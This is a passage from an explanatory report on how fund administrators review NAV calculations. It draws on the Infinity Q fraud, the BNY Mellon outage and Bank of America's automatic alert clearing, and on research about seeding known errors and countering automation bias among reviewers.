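Infinity Q, a New York investment firm, ran a mutual fund and a hedge fund that held many privately negotiated derivatives. These had no market price, so the firm told investors that an independent pricing service valued them. The SEC's *Complaint* (2022) against the firm's founder, James Velissaris, alleges that he controlled the service's valuations for at least four years. He pleaded guilty to securities fraud in November 2022, and a court sentenced him to 15 years in prison the following April, according to a later SEC filing. The plea leaves little doubt that he committed fraud, but many of the details below remain allegations.

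The pricing service supplied the models, but Velissaris entered the terms of each trade and chose which model to use. For some complicated derivatives, the service had written custom models whose code customers could edit. Velissaris edited this code, which changed the value without changing the terms shown on the main screen. Anyone who wanted to see the code had to click a small box.

One of these derivatives, a corridor variance swap, pays its buyer more when an index moves a lot, but counts only the days when the index is between two agreed levels. In the code for one such swap, Velissaris replaced "and" with "or". The model then counted every day, because the index is always above the lower level *or* below the upper one. When SEC staff changed the word back, the swap's calculated value fell by about $5m.

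Another swap paid only if the index was above 3,849.97. The index stood at 3,774.88 when the trade began, so the swap was not earning anything. Velissaris lowered that threshold by 200 in the code, and the mutual fund recorded the position at about $274,000 the next day. The swap expired worthless five months later.

#### What the administrator and the auditor checked

By 2017 the administrator was downloading values directly from the pricing service and using them to calculate the mutual fund's daily NAV. This control normally stops a manager from changing a price on its way to the administrator, but it did not help here because Velissaris had changed the price before it left the service.

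The administrator knew that Infinity Q could change inputs or adjust the models. In an email exchange in April 2018, it told Infinity Q that it would therefore count any value it did not download directly as priced by the manager. The concern was right, but it also applied to the values the administrator did download. (The SEC's two complaints differ on whether Infinity Q's side of this exchange went to the administrator or to representatives of the fund's board.) Neither complaint describes the administrator comparing the inputs with the trade documents, but neither was brought against the administrator, so the omission doesn't prove that it made no such check.

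The auditor went further in the mutual fund's 2020 audit. It picked a swap that the fund valued at more than $22m and had an outside expert revalue it, which is close to what a careful second approver should do. But the auditor told Velissaris which swap it had chosen, and the expert worked from a term sheet that Infinity Q supplied. Velissaris altered the term sheet the same day and had staff replace the original with it on the auditor's document portal. The expert arrived at a value close to the fund's. A later valuation based on the real terms came to $4.6m, and the swap paid about $4m when it ended that December.

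Getting the terms directly from the bank on the other side of the trade would probably have exposed the forgery. In February 2021 the auditor noticed that Infinity Q had replaced more documents and asked why. Velissaris said he had wanted to make sure the final versions were there. That month the auditor also asked the board's representatives to test whether the inputs in the pricing models matched the term sheets for a sample of positions. The arrangement had needed this check from the start, though even a perfect match would prove little if the manager supplied the term sheets or had changed the models' code.

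#### The warnings that people did see

Scott Lindell was Infinity Q's chief risk officer, head of operations and chief compliance officer, and sat on its valuation committee. The SEC's *Complaint* (2022) alleges that he was negligent. In December 2019 he compared the funds' values with those of a bank that had traded with them, found large differences and emailed Velissaris about them. When they spoke, Velissaris reassured him, and he took no further action. He responded the same way when a swap paid $430,000 less than its recorded value the day before, and when he learned of allegations that some reported values were mathematically impossible.

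The differences were sometimes very large. At the end of May 2020, the mutual fund recorded gains of $15.8m and $15.7m on two swaps. The next day, the bank on the other side of the trades put the gains at about $72,000 and $66,000.

Several simple checks would have raised exceptions:

- The two funds held equal shares of one trade, but at the end of November 2020 one fund valued its share at $8.5m and the other at $10.7m.
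- Some models assumed more than 365 business days in a year, and one assumed 430.
- Of 156 corridor swaps in the mutual fund on 30 November 2020, only 24 used the standard corridor model, which Velissaris could not edit. The pricing service had told him to use it 17 months earlier.
- The service's audit trail recorded hundreds of changes to the terms of a single trade, although the real terms had not changed.

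These require access to the other fund's records or to the pricing service's settings and history, but not an opinion about what a variance swap is worth. A reviewer who sees only a downloaded price doesn't have that access.

A valuation firm hired by the board later recalculated the mutual fund's NAV:

| Date | Reported NAV | Recalculated NAV | Overvalued by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2017 | $173m | $171m | 1.3% |
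| 31 December 2018 | $429m | $400m | 7.1% |
| 31 December 2019 | $770m | $678m | 13.6% |
| 31 March 2020 | $1,052m | $635m | 65.8% |
| 31 December 2020 | $1,808m | $1,399m | 29.2% |

Someone who invested $10,000 in Infinity Q's fund at its 31 March 2020 price received shares worth about $6,030. The fund reported a gain of 8.95% for the first quarter of 2020, while its benchmark lost 8.98%. Any check against the benchmark should have flagged that gap of nearly 18 percentage points. But Infinity Q's marketing had said the strategy might do well when markets fell, which a reviewer could have accepted as the explanation.

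The SEC's investigation exposed the scheme. Its staff asked for documents in May 2020 and interviewed Velissaris twice that November. Infinity Q sent them screenshots of the models, but these showed only the main screen, with the unaltered terms. The staff found the edits after getting their own read-only access to the pricing service, and raised them with Infinity Q's lawyers in February 2021. The fund stopped redemptions later that month.

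By September 2020 the two funds together were overvalued by more than $1bn. Velissaris had received at least $26.9m in profits from their fees since 2019. The SEC's *Infinity Q Diversified Alpha Fund* (2022) announces a settled action against the mutual fund for mispricing its NAV and a request for a special master to oversee the return of the remaining money to investors.

### BNY Mellon and SunGard: no result to review

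In August 2015, accountants at BNY Mellon had no values from the system to approve, whereas in the first two cases people approved wrong ones. A supplier, SunGard, hosted and supported the bank's accounting platform, InvestOne. According to SunGard's account in InvestmentNews' *Massachusetts' Galvin investigates fund pricing glitches* (2015), the platform collapsed after maintenance on its operating system on Saturday 22 August. Problems for funds began on Monday 24 August. National Law Review's *Technical Difficulties at BNY Mellon Impact Processing of Net Asset Values* (2015) reports that they affected 66 fund accounting clients.

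Massachusetts' investigation of the BNY Mellon pricing glitch involved about 1,200 mutual funds, according to Reuters' *BNY Mellon to pay $3 million after Massachusetts probe of funds glitch*. Kerber and McLaughlin (2015) report in *Massachusetts regulator investigates BNY Mellon fund pricing snafu* that the glitch disrupted pricing for more than $400bn of fund assets.

The NAVs were late, so it was already clear that something was wrong. The investigation examined how the bank had prepared for such a failure. InvestmentNews' *BNY Mellon agrees to pay Massachusetts $3 million over computer glitch* (2016) reports the finding that it had no backup plan. William Galvin, Massachusetts' top securities regulator, said that banks are expected to oversee their suppliers and plan for failures in their suppliers' systems, according to American Banker's *BNY Mellon to Pay $3M to Settle Probe of System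 Outage*. The $3m settlement works out at about $2,500 a fund, or $7.50 for every $1m of assets affected. It does not measure investors' losses or the bank's spending on remediation.

This case comes closest to testing whether people can do the work when the automation stops, but the test is incomplete. The finding that the bank had no plan doesn't show whether its accountants could still calculate a NAV by hand, because even skilled people would have failed without data, instructions or enough time.

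Suppose an accountant at the invented 100-fund desk needs three hours to rebuild one fund's NAV from the custodian's statement and an outside price list. The reviewers have 12 hours between them, so they could rebuild four NAVs. The other 96 funds would need an estimate or have to wait.

The simplest estimate is the previous day's NAV, which can be badly wrong when markets move. If the correct NAV has fallen by 4%, from €20.00 to €19.20, publishing €20.00 again overstates it by 4.2%. Adjusting the previous day's NAV by the movement of the fund's benchmark is better. If the benchmark has fallen by 3.6%, the estimate is €19.28, which is only 0.4% too high. But after three such days without a proper calculation, the error exceeds 1%, the materiality threshold for Luxembourg equity funds.

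A desk in this situation therefore needs to know in advance which funds it will rebuild first, where it can get positions and prices without the failed system, and how long it may keep using estimates. It also can't rely on its usual exceptions, because if the platform that runs the checks has failed, the queue can be empty even when valuations are wrong.

### Bank of America: one clearance became a standing rule

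Banks use software to flag payments that may involve money laundering or breach sanctions. An analyst then clears each alert as a false alarm or passes it on for investigation. This resembles exception review at a fund administrator, except that the reviewer is looking for crime instead of a wrong price.

On 13 October 2026, three US authorities penalised Bank of America for failures in this monitoring: FinCEN (the Treasury's financial crime bureau), the OCC (a bank regulator) and OFAC (which enforces sanctions). Crowley and Priamursky (2026) summarise the orders for the law firm Lowenstein Sandler in *What A $1.2 Billion Lesson Means For Your AI Strategy*. They put the total penalty at $1.2bn, including $750m to the OCC and $11.6m to OFAC. The details here come from their summary, and their firm sells advice on governing automated tools.

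Once an analyst had cleared an alert as a false alarm, the system automatically released every later payment whose alert matched the same criteria. These payments went out with no written explanation and without anyone seeing the alerts first.

A second shortcut set some risk scores to zero for certain customers with exempt status, even where their transactions might have been criminal. A fund administrator could easily do something similar. Because the prices of private loans rarely change, it might exempt them from the stale-price check using a setting that also switches off the check on their interest.

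People were not keeping up with the alerts that did reach them. From 2019 to 2023, the bank did not investigate between 18% and 44% of the suspicious activity that its system captured. In 2024 it had a backlog of 200,000 alerts with no investigator assigned. The $1.2bn therefore covers much more than the automatic releases.

Regulators had acted on the bank's controls before. Bloomberg Law's *BofA Reaches Anti-Money-Laundering Consent Agreement With OCC* (2024) describes an order that required corrective action and an independent consultant but imposed no fine. According to Crowley and Priamursky, the OCC found that the bank had not adequately resolved the problems by 2026.

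#### Why even a correct clearance is a poor rule

A correct sign-off can still let errors through if software applies it to later breaks. Suppose a NAV desk gets five cash breaks a day that look like late dividends, or 1,250 a year, and one in 40 is really an error such as a duplicate entry. The first break a reviewer sees has a 97.5% chance of being harmless. If the reviewer correctly accepts it and the software then clears all similar breaks, about 31 errors a year will pass unreviewed. Reviewers who checked every break and found 80% of the errors would miss about six.

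One clearance is far too little evidence for a rule. By the rule of thumb used earlier for stale prices, the desk would need to examine 3,000 breaks properly and find no errors before it could be fairly confident that the true error rate was below one in 1,000. At five breaks a day, that would take more than two years.

A past clearance also cannot explain today's difference. It shows only that a similar item was acceptable on another day, perhaps for a reason that no longer applies. It can still give a reviewer useful background, such as the fact that a custodian posted its last four dividends a day late. If a firm wants software to act on that pattern, the earlier conditions for automatic clearing still apply, and the rule should also name the custodian, give the reason and have an end date. The software then clears the break on the evidence of the next day's bank statement, and the past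 decisions only explain why it waited for that statement.

Crowley and Priamursky say it is unclear whether the bank used AI, and describe systems that followed fixed rules. They argue that if a readable rule can fail for nearly seven years, tools whose reasoning is harder to check carry greater risks. This is plausible, but the case supports it only partly, because a readable rule helps only if someone reads it and tests what it lets through. When a model learns from thousands of past clearances, however, the same problem is harder to undo because there may be no single rule to find and delete.

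### Whether AI has caused a wrong NAV

That question cannot be answered from these cases. The accountants at Morgan Keegan typed adjustments into a spreadsheet, Velissaris edited code by hand, and InvestOne failed after maintenance on its operating system. Bank of America's software, which did not calculate NAVs, may or may not have included AI.

If no NAV error from 2025 or 2026 had yet been publicly blamed on AI, that would be only weak reassurance. Luxembourg's published figures do not include the causes of NAV errors, and a firm may well record a mistake as human error when a person signed off a price that software recommended. Errors can also take years to discover. Infinity Q's published values were wrong from at least February 2017, and the fund did not stop redemptions until February 2021. Many of the AI agents now used in fund administration have not been running for that long. An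 administrator can keep better records than the public ones by noting, for each error, whether software proposed the decision and whether the reviewer changed it.

### Four different failures

Most of these errors had causes other than poor attention, so a firm that responds to a wrong NAV by telling its reviewers to be more careful will usually leave the cause unaddressed.

| Failure | What happens | Example from the cases | Would a more careful reviewer have stopped it? |
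|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | The evidence is available, but nobody examines it | Alerts at Bank of America that waited with no investigator | Only with enough staff to reach them |
| Independence | The person under review controls the evidence | The forged term sheet at Infinity Q | Only by getting the terms from someone else |
| Authority | Somebody sees the problem but cannot or will not stop the release | Price adjustments at Morgan Keegan | Only with the power to refuse them |
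| Fallback | The system stops and there is no other way to get a reliable figure | BNY Mellon's missing backup plan | No |

Most of the cases involve more than one of these. Morgan Keegan's accountants lacked authority, but at least one broker's prices also lacked independence. At Infinity Q, Lindell compared the values with a bank's, so he had independent evidence and had paid attention to it. The review failed when he took his doubts to the firm's founder, who controlled the firm and had set the values, and accepted his answer. Lindell also received millions of dollars in bonuses and shared profits, which gave him a reason to accept it. The automatic releases at Bank of America don't fit the table neatly, because the software had removed the reviewer.

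Four cases are too few to show how common each failure is, and regulators' cases are unrepresentative. Fraud and very large breakdowns lead to penalties and press releases. A tired accountant's mistake in accepting a stale bond price, which costs a fund €30,000, usually leads to neither, so ordinary lapses of attention are probably far more common than these cases suggest.

The distinction matters most when a firm chooses its remedy. A second signature would not have helped at Infinity Q if both people had worked from the same download. At Morgan Keegan, an accountant with orders to ignore the brokers' quotes would have gained nothing from better data. Before a firm decides that an error was due to a careless reviewer, it should therefore find out who supplied the reviewer's evidence, whether the reviewer had any doubts, and who could have held the NAV.

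## Measuring whether the review still catches errors

An approval rate reveals little about whether reviewers catch errors. At the invented desk, the software flags 240 prices a day, of which 6 are wrong. A perfect reviewer would approve 97.5% of these exceptions, one who finds 80% of the errors would approve 98%, and one who reads nothing would approve 100%. With the tighter 3% tolerance, 693 of 700 exceptions are false alarms, so a perfect reviewer would approve 99%, as would one who rejected seven at random.

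The number of exceptions cleared and the time taken to clear them help a manager plan staffing, but they are worse guides to whether the review catches errors, because both improve when people stop reading. At 10 seconds an item, the desk would clear its queue in 40 minutes instead of 12 hours.

Counting the errors that reviewers catch is better, but a count of 4.8 a day could be 80% of 6 errors or 40% of 12. If a vendor's feed gets worse, the count can rise while reviewers catch a smaller share of the errors.

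A desk might also divide the errors it caught before release by all the errors it knows about, but this figure rises when people look less for errors that reviewers missed. Suppose reviewers catch 1,200 errors in a year and miss 300, of which clients and auditors later find 30. The desk would report that it caught 98% of known errors (1,200 of 1,230), when its true detection rate is 80%.

### What a SOC 1 report tests

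Clients rarely see the exception queue. They usually get a SOC 1 report, in which an independent auditor gives an opinion on the administrator's controls over work that affects its clients' accounts. Citco, a large fund administrator, announced an unqualified opinion for 2025 in its 22nd consecutive annual report of this kind.

The international standard for these reports is ISAE 3402, reproduced in the Malaysian Institute of Accountants' *Assurance Reports on Controls at a Service Organization* (2022). A type 1 report covers the design of the controls on a single date. A type 2 report also covers whether they worked throughout a period, and lists the auditor's tests and results. For a type 2 report, the auditor has to find out who applied each control, how, and how consistently, and can't rely only on asking staff. The auditor also has to consider whether the people who applied the controls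 had the competence and authority to do so.

What an auditor tests depends largely on how the administrator describes the control. If the description is "a reviewer approves all exceptions before release", an auditor may pick 40 exceptions and confirm only that each was approved. If it is "for any price move above 5%, the reviewer compares the share count with the custodian's record and attaches the record", the auditor can open the record and repeat the comparison. The standard requires the auditor to judge whether a control, operated as described, would address the risk, so a vague description ought to fail. A client can also read the description and make that judgment.

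The PCAOB, the American audit regulator, tells auditors in *Staff Audit Practice Alert No. 11* (2013) that verifying a sign-off provides "little or no evidence by itself" that a review works. The alert covers audits of listed companies, not SOC 1 reports, but the reasoning applies to both. In its worked example, the auditor obtains the information the reviewer used, repeats the analysis and compares the results. The auditor also considers whether the threshold for investigating differences is low enough, and whether the system-generated report behind the review, which for a NAV desk is the exception queue, is complete and accurate.

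The alert also warns auditors that finding no errors in the accounts doesn't show that a control works. PCAOB's *Observations From 2010 Inspections of Domestic Annually Inspected Firms* (2012) reports that inspectors found too little evidence for the auditor's opinion on internal control in 46 of the 309 audits they inspected in 2010.

Reworking a small sample of exceptions, however carefully, gives little information about the detection rate. Suppose an auditor reworks 40 accepted exceptions from the invented desk and would recognise any error among them. The auditor has an 82% chance of finding nothing wrong if the reviewers catch 80% of errors, and still a 54% chance if they catch only 40%, so a clean sample doesn't rule out that the desk misses most of its errors.

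KPMG's *SOC Reporting Benchmarking* (2024) analysed more than 400 control reports that the firm issued in the UK between 2021 and 2023, 60% of them for financial services. Only 2% of type 2 reports had no deviations, the ISAE 3402 term for cases where a control failed the auditor's test. KPMG calls these "exceptions", but "deviations" avoids confusion with flagged prices. About 20% of all reports carried a qualified opinion, typically because of problems with IT controls or the oversight of third parties.

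Management reviews made up 40% of the controls but only 30% of the deviations, while system access controls made up 8% of the controls and 17% of the deviations. Reviews may be more reliable, or their failures may be harder to detect. An auditor can see that a former employee still has a working login, but a careless review leaves the same signature as a careful one. KPMG's figures don't show which explanation is right. The report also concludes that manual controls are more likely to fail, since they account for 89% of deviations, but only 12% to 15% of controls were automated, so the difference in failure rates is small.

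A client should read the full auditor's report, not just the opinion. ISAE 3402 requires the auditor to report every deviation found, even one too small to affect the opinion. The report may leave out the controls of a supplier, such as the firm that hosts a reconciliation agent, and cover only how the administrator monitors that supplier. Some controls may be the client's responsibility, and the auditor won't have tested those. The administrator also needs its own monitoring because, under the standard, the auditor's report is not a substitute for it.

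### How to plant errors safely

The most direct way to measure a detection rate is to place known errors in the queue and count how many of them reviewers find. A programme of seeded errors could work as follows.

1. Choose realistic types and sizes. The easiest method is to undo something real, such as the booking of a share split that took effect today, or to enter a second time a dividend the fund really received. The company's notice and the bank statement then exist, so a reviewer who checks properly can find the truth. With an invented split there is no notice, and reviewers soon learn that a missing notice means a test. The desk's error log suggests which types to use, but it contains only errors that somebody recognised, so the firm should add some that the log lacks. A few seeds should be large enough to reach the materiality threshold, and others only just large enough to raise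 an exception.

2. Insert them in a copy of the books or behind a release block. With a copy, the reviewers' queue contains the seeds, but the NAV comes from the untouched books, to which the software transfers decisions on genuine items. With a release block, the seeds go into the live system, which refuses to release the NAV while any seed remains. The copy costs more to build but is safer. If something goes wrong with it, the worst result is usually a spoiled test, whereas a failed block can publish a wrong NAV.

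3. Keep reviewers unaware of which items are seeds. They should know that the programme exists, but someone outside the desk should hold the list and vary the timing. The system must also stop any message about a seed from reaching a vendor or client. Using old data in a separate session is simpler, but people probably try harder when they know it is a test, as the mammography study suggests.

4. Remove every seed before release. As soon as the reviewer decides, the software should reveal the seed and restore the correct figure, so that an escalation doesn't hold up the NAV. The reviewer still has to check the genuine item underneath. Before release, the number removed must equal the number inserted, and the NAV must match, to the cent, a calculation that never contained the seeds.

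5. Score by type. An escalation for the right reason counts as a find, and so does a proper correction. Replacing one wrong figure with another does not. The firm should also record how often reviewers object to correct items, because someone who escalates everything would score 100%.

Where the firm inserts a seeded error determines what it tests. A seeded error in the raw price feed tests the automated checks as well as the reviewers, and it may never become an exception. The firm should score seeded errors that never reach the review queue separately from those that do.

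Some firms will understandably want to pause seeding test errors during market turmoil, but this would leave the detection rate unmeasured on the days when reviewers have the least time.

### Planted threats in airport screening

*One year later*, by Schwaninger and Wales, traces the idea to a 1964 work by Donald Broadbent that discusses people monitoring radar and inspecting industrial products. Airports now use it on a large scale. Their X-ray machines project stored images of bombs, guns and knives into the pictures of passengers' bags, typically 1% to 4% of them. A screener who suspects a threat presses a button, and the system immediately shows whether it was a test image. If it was, the screener has to examine the bag again with the test image removed.

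*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) is the largest test of whether the scores reflect how well screeners detect real threats. It covers 1.2 million projected images and 728 screeners at one European airport over four years. The researchers compared the scores with results from nearly 1,200 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint.

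Screeners who found more of the projected images also found more of the real items. A screener whose score was one standard deviation higher had almost 50% higher odds of passing a covert test. This is good evidence that planted errors can distinguish stronger reviewers from weaker ones.

However, the scores overstated how many real threats people would find. Screeners detected 79% of the real items and a larger share of the images. Buser and colleagues suggest this is because some images are unrealistic and easy to detect, and cite earlier research in which screeners judged about a third of the images at another airport to look artificial. Likewise, a NAV desk that finds 80% of its seeded errors should not assume it finds 80% of real ones. A wrong trade file sent through the manager's usual channel, with a release block in place, would be closer to a covert test.

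Scores at the airport also rose over the four years. The airport replaced at least 10% of the images each year, but the study could not separate improvement in skill from familiarity with the images. As more screeners scored near the maximum, their scores also became less useful for telling them apart. A NAV desk should therefore retire each seed after a few uses and replace any that everybody finds.

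The airport's system did not properly record false alarms either. Screeners rejected many bags for ordinary reasons, such as too much liquid, so the researchers couldn't tell whether high scorers were more perceptive or just pressed the button more often.

### What 50 seeds can show

If a desk plants 50 seeds in a quarter, fewer than one a day, and its reviewers find 30, the measured detection rate is 60%. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 46% to 72% (95% Wilson interval). At 3 minutes each, the seeds take only two and a half hours of reviewing in the whole quarter.

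These invented results show what the total can hide:

| Type of seed | Planted | Found | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price jump | 20 | 19 | 95% | 76% to 99% |
| Duplicate dividend | 15 | 9 | 60% | 36% to 80% |
| Unbooked change in share count | 10 | 2 | 20% | 6% to 51% |
| Stale bond price | 5 | 0 | 0% | 0% to 43% |
| Total | 50 | 30 | 60% | 46% to 72% |

This desk is good at price jumps and probably poor at share counts. Its totals are comparable only if the mix of seeds stays the same. If the next quarter's seeds were 35 price jumps and 5 of each other type, the same performance would give a total of about 75%. Weighting each type equally gives a score of 44%. Gronewald and colleagues, in their work on ranked ledger entries, also allow weights based on a risk assessment. If a firm gave share counts three times the weight of any other type, this desk would score 36%.

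Fifty seeds are enough to show that a review has nearly stopped working, but not to track small changes. If the true catch rate fell from 80% one quarter to 60% the next, comparing 50 seeds from each quarter would show a statistically significant difference only about 60% of the time. With 80 seeds per quarter, the chance of detecting the drop rises to roughly 80%. Reviewers also tend to have good and bad evenings, so several seeds on one evening provide less information than the same number spread over several evenings.

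Judging individuals takes many more test images. Hofer and Schwaninger (2005), in *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance*, recommend combining data over time and accounting for each image's difficulty. Buser and colleagues measured reliability, the share of variation in people's scores that reflects real differences rather than chance. About 100 images per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, as long as average scores stayed below 90%. Decisions that affect someone's job require at least 0.8, which took 159 to 324 images, depending on the period.

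Reliability changes with the number of tests according to a formula that fitted the airport's data well:

new reliability = k × old reliability ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × old reliability)

Here k is the new number of tests divided by the old one. If four reviewers share 50 seeds, each gets about 12, so k is about 0.125 and the reliability falls from 0.7 to about 0.23. More than three quarters of the variation in their scores would then be due to luck. This assumes that fund reviewers differ about as much as screeners do, which nobody has tested. At that pace it would take two years to give each reviewer 100 seeds. Until then, the firm should use the results to judge the desk as a whole and to show reviewers what they missed, but not to rank them or set their bonuses.

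### Errors that never reach the queue

Seeds in the queue don't measure how many wrong prices the software failed to flag. On the invented desk, 2 of the 39,760 unflagged prices are wrong each day. A random daily sample of 500 of them would contain an error once every 40 days on average. At one minute a price, finding each error would take more than 330 hours of work.

In a year the sample would probably turn up about six errors. That would put the true number between 0.7 and 4 a day, a useful estimate but a slow one to get. Two months without finding an error would be very weak evidence that the true number is low.

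A second independent source works much better than a random sample because software can compare every price. Suppose the second source differs noticeably on 400 of the unflagged prices each day, including one of the two errors. A person who checks all 400 finds an error every day, with less work than checking the random sample of 500. The comparison need not run daily if its purpose is to measure the automated checks. The two prices must have separate origins.

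Risk-weighted sampling also helps. The firm draws most of its sample from prices where errors are likely or costly, such as those from a single broker, manual overrides, new asset types and holdings with a recent corporate action. Suppose this group accounts for 2,000 of the unflagged prices and contains one of the two errors. A sample of 500 from the group finds an error every four days on average, ten times as often as a sample of the whole book. To estimate the total, the firm has to count each error from this group as four, because it sampled one price in four. It should also keep a small random sample of all other prices, since otherwise it will find errors only where it expects them.

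The food-assistance simulation by Chohlas-Wood shows why people should also check cases the AI does not flag. In the simulation, 27 jurisdictions started with payment error rates of 6% or more. Checking only flagged cases brought 19 of them below 6%, while adding checks of unflagged cases, starting with the riskiest, brought 26 below it. The simulated AI could not detect income that an applicant never reported, so checking its flags could not uncover that income. The detection rates are assumptions, but the same limit applies to a NAV desk whose software has never processed a side letter.

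### What the review is worth

A detection rate doesn't show whether the review is worth its cost. For that, a firm can use this formula:

value of the review = errors caught because of it × average loss avoided − reviewer time − cost of delay − harm from wrong corrections

The review should be credited with stopping an error only if the check on the whole NAV would not have stopped it before release.

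Suppose the invented desk's queue contains 6 errors a day, one of which another control would stop. Each of the other 5 would cost investors €500 on average. Reviewers' time costs €720 a day (12 hours at €60). Late NAVs cost an average of €80 a day, and reviewers' wrong changes to correct figures cost another €200. Review therefore costs €1,000 a day in total.

| Detection rate | Errors caught because of the review | Loss avoided | Cost | Value per day |
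|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4 | €2,000 | €1,000 | €1,000 |
| 40% | 2 | €1,000 | €1,000 | €0 |
| 20% | 1 | €500 | €1,000 | −€500 |

The break-even detection rate is the cost of review divided by the loss that perfect review would avoid, which is 40% here (€1,000 ÷ (5 × €500)). A desk that caught 60% of 50 seeded errors could be reasonably confident that its detection rate was above 40%, since the confidence interval starts at 46%, though real errors may be harder to find than seeded ones. If better software left only 2 such errors a day in a queue of the same size, reviewers would have to find both to break even.

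Reviewers who rubber-stamp don't spend the full 12 hours. If they take 2 hours, catch 5% of the errors and never delay or change anything, the review costs €120 and avoids a loss of €125. The firm loses the €1,000 a day that a good review would be worth, even though the review looks harmless on a budget sheet, and its clients still believe that somebody is checking.

The average loss is the least reliable figure in this calculation because it depends so much on rare errors. An average of €500 could mean that ordinary errors cost €140 each and one error a year costs €450,000. Over the year, a reviewer who finds 80% of the ordinary errors but misses the large one is worth about −€440 a day, while one who finds only 40% but catches the large one is worth about €1,080. The firm should therefore include some large errors among those it plants, and report the share of money at risk that reviewers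 catch as well as the share of errors.

Published comparisons often leave out parts of the cost. Chohlas-Wood counts the labour of reviewing but not the time spent correcting errors, and notes that the simulation doesn't measure how much reviews delay payments. On a NAV desk, corrections and delays come just before the deadline, so they are too important to omit.

### Warning signs and their innocent explanations

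Between tests, the system log can suggest where to look. None of these signs proves that reviewers have stopped checking.

| Sign | Innocent explanation | How to tell |
|---|---|---|
| Many exceptions have identical comments | One security caused the same exception in 30 funds, or the system supplies standard wording | See whether the exceptions share a cause, and whether the attached evidence fits each one |
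| Reviewers clear items too fast to have opened the evidence | They examined the evidence once and cleared a group together, or had it open in another system | Check access records for both systems and time a colleague doing the same check |
| Approvals bunch just before the deadline | A late feed held everything up, or the approver reads items as they come in and signs them together | Compare the approvals with the times when files arrived and when the approver opened each item |
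| Clients or auditors find errors after release | Even a good review misses some, or a client has started to check more closely | Find out whether the error was in the queue, who cleared it and what they had looked at |

Clearing times are the most useful of these because they can rule out a proper check. If opening the company's notice and the share count takes at least a minute, a reviewer who clears 40 unrelated items in 10 minutes cannot have done it for all of them. Slow clearing doesn't show that the reviewer checked properly, since they may have been on the phone. If a firm sets a minimum time, reviewers will mostly learn to wait before they click.

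Errors found by outsiders deserve the most attention, though their number is hard to interpret. A desk that catches 80% of the 1,500 errors in its queue each year still misses 300, so one complaint doesn't show that review is getting worse. ISAE 3402 mentions customer complaints and regulators' comments among the information a firm can use to monitor its controls. Each case also gives the firm a record of what the reviewer did with a real error, which seeded errors can't provide. If three clients in a row report unbooked changes in share counts, the firm should immediately seed errors of that type to test the review, even if the overall score for the quarter looked fine.

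## Changing the review so that it keeps working

Suppose a desk seeds errors to test its reviewers, and they find nearly every price jump but only one in five unbooked changes in share count. Telling them to concentrate would probably achieve little. They may be short of time or trust the drafted explanations too much, or the screen may hide the share count, and each problem needs a different fix.

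The experiments on remedies used students, online workers and pilots, not NAV reviewers, so they are only a guide to what to try first. After each change, the desk should plant the same mix of errors as before to check whether the change worked.

### Cutting false alarms

With fewer false alarms, reviewers have more time for each item and more reason to expect an error in it. The experiment in which auditors grew less sceptical as false alarms rose supports this, though it did not test the effect of reducing them.

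Grouping exceptions by cause is the method that takes the least effort. On the invented desk, it turns 240 flagged lines into 80 cases, one for each security. But it can also hide an error. If a missing dollar rate makes 60 holdings fail and one of them also has a wrong price, a reviewer who fixes the rate may close all 60. The software should rerun the checks after the fix and remove any line that still fails from the group.

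Retiring redundant rules takes more work, and a rule that has found nothing for a year may be the only one that would catch a rare fault. Before deleting it, the firm can keep running it for a quarter without sending its exceptions to reviewers. The firm can also plant an error of the kind the rule was written to catch and see whether another rule flags it.

The firm can use later sampling to decide whether to renew an automatic-clearing rule when it expires. Suppose 20 of the 80 cases each day qualify, and the firm limits their combined effect on any fund to €25,000, or 0.1 cent a unit. The next morning, away from the deadline, someone spends half an hour reworking five of them. After 60 working days, they have reworked 300. If they found no errors, the true error rate is probably below 1% (3 ÷ 300), and the firm can renew the rule for another quarter. If nobody did the sampling, the rule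 lapses and the cases go back to the queue.

Even at 1%, the software would pass 12 small errors a quarter. They could add up if they had one cause, so the firm should also limit their total for each price source and currency across all its funds.

### Showing reviewers how the software fails

Reviewers who have never seen the software fail have little reason to check it. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (2008), Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey tested whether seeing failures in training helps. They used the spacecraft simulation in which students had earlier opened too few readings before accepting a diagnosis. All 23 engineering students were told that the automated aid could fail, and during training about half also worked through two faults that the aid had not reported.

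In the test, 80% of the students who had only heard the warning overlooked the first fault that the aid missed, compared with 18% of those who had already experienced such misses. For the next fault the aid missed, the figures were 22% and 18%, presumably because both groups had by then experienced a miss.

The benefit did not carry over when the aid gave a wrong diagnosis, which 74% of the students followed, about equally in both groups. Bahner and colleagues describe an earlier experiment with the opposite pattern. Students who had met wrong diagnoses in training checked later diagnoses more thoroughly, but did no more checking than before when the aid was silent. Training for a NAV desk therefore needs to include both a convincing but wrong explanation and an error that raised no exception. It should also teach reviewers how to interpret the evidence, because a fifth of the students who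 followed the wrong diagnosis had opened every reading needed to disprove it.

*Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, compared three kinds of instruction in a simulated flight task with 144 students. An automated aid gave six wrong directions. Students told they could check its directions followed 3.8 of the six on average, and those told they must check followed 3.3. Students taught about the typical errors people make with automation, and how to avoid them, followed 2.6, significantly fewer than either other group. Adding the word "Verify" to every direction made no difference, which is discouraging for firms whose reviewers tick a box to confirm they have checked. None of the training helped students notice events that the aid failed to announce.

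These results are compatible with the conclusion in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* that training does not prevent automation bias, since even the best-trained students followed more than two in five of the wrong directions. Still, a short training session each quarter takes little effort. The desk's own missed errors are the best material because the original records still exist. The session should also include some correct suggestions, because reviewers who see only failures may start objecting to correct figures.

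### Handing some work back to people

Another remedy is to switch off part of the automation for a while. In *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*, Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996) had people fly a simulation for three 30-minute sessions while software monitored the engines. Everyone was poor at noticing the software's failures during the first 40 minutes. Some participants then monitored the engines themselves for ten minutes. After the software took over again, they detected significantly more of its failures than participants who had never monitored the engines themselves.

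A period of manual work was an equally effective remedy whether everyone did it or only those with poor detection did. A NAV desk should give the manual work to everyone, because a few seeded errors per person are not enough to identify the weaker reviewers reliably. Each evening, for example, one reviewer could spend half an hour checking part of a fund with the flags and suggestions hidden, then compare the findings with the software's.

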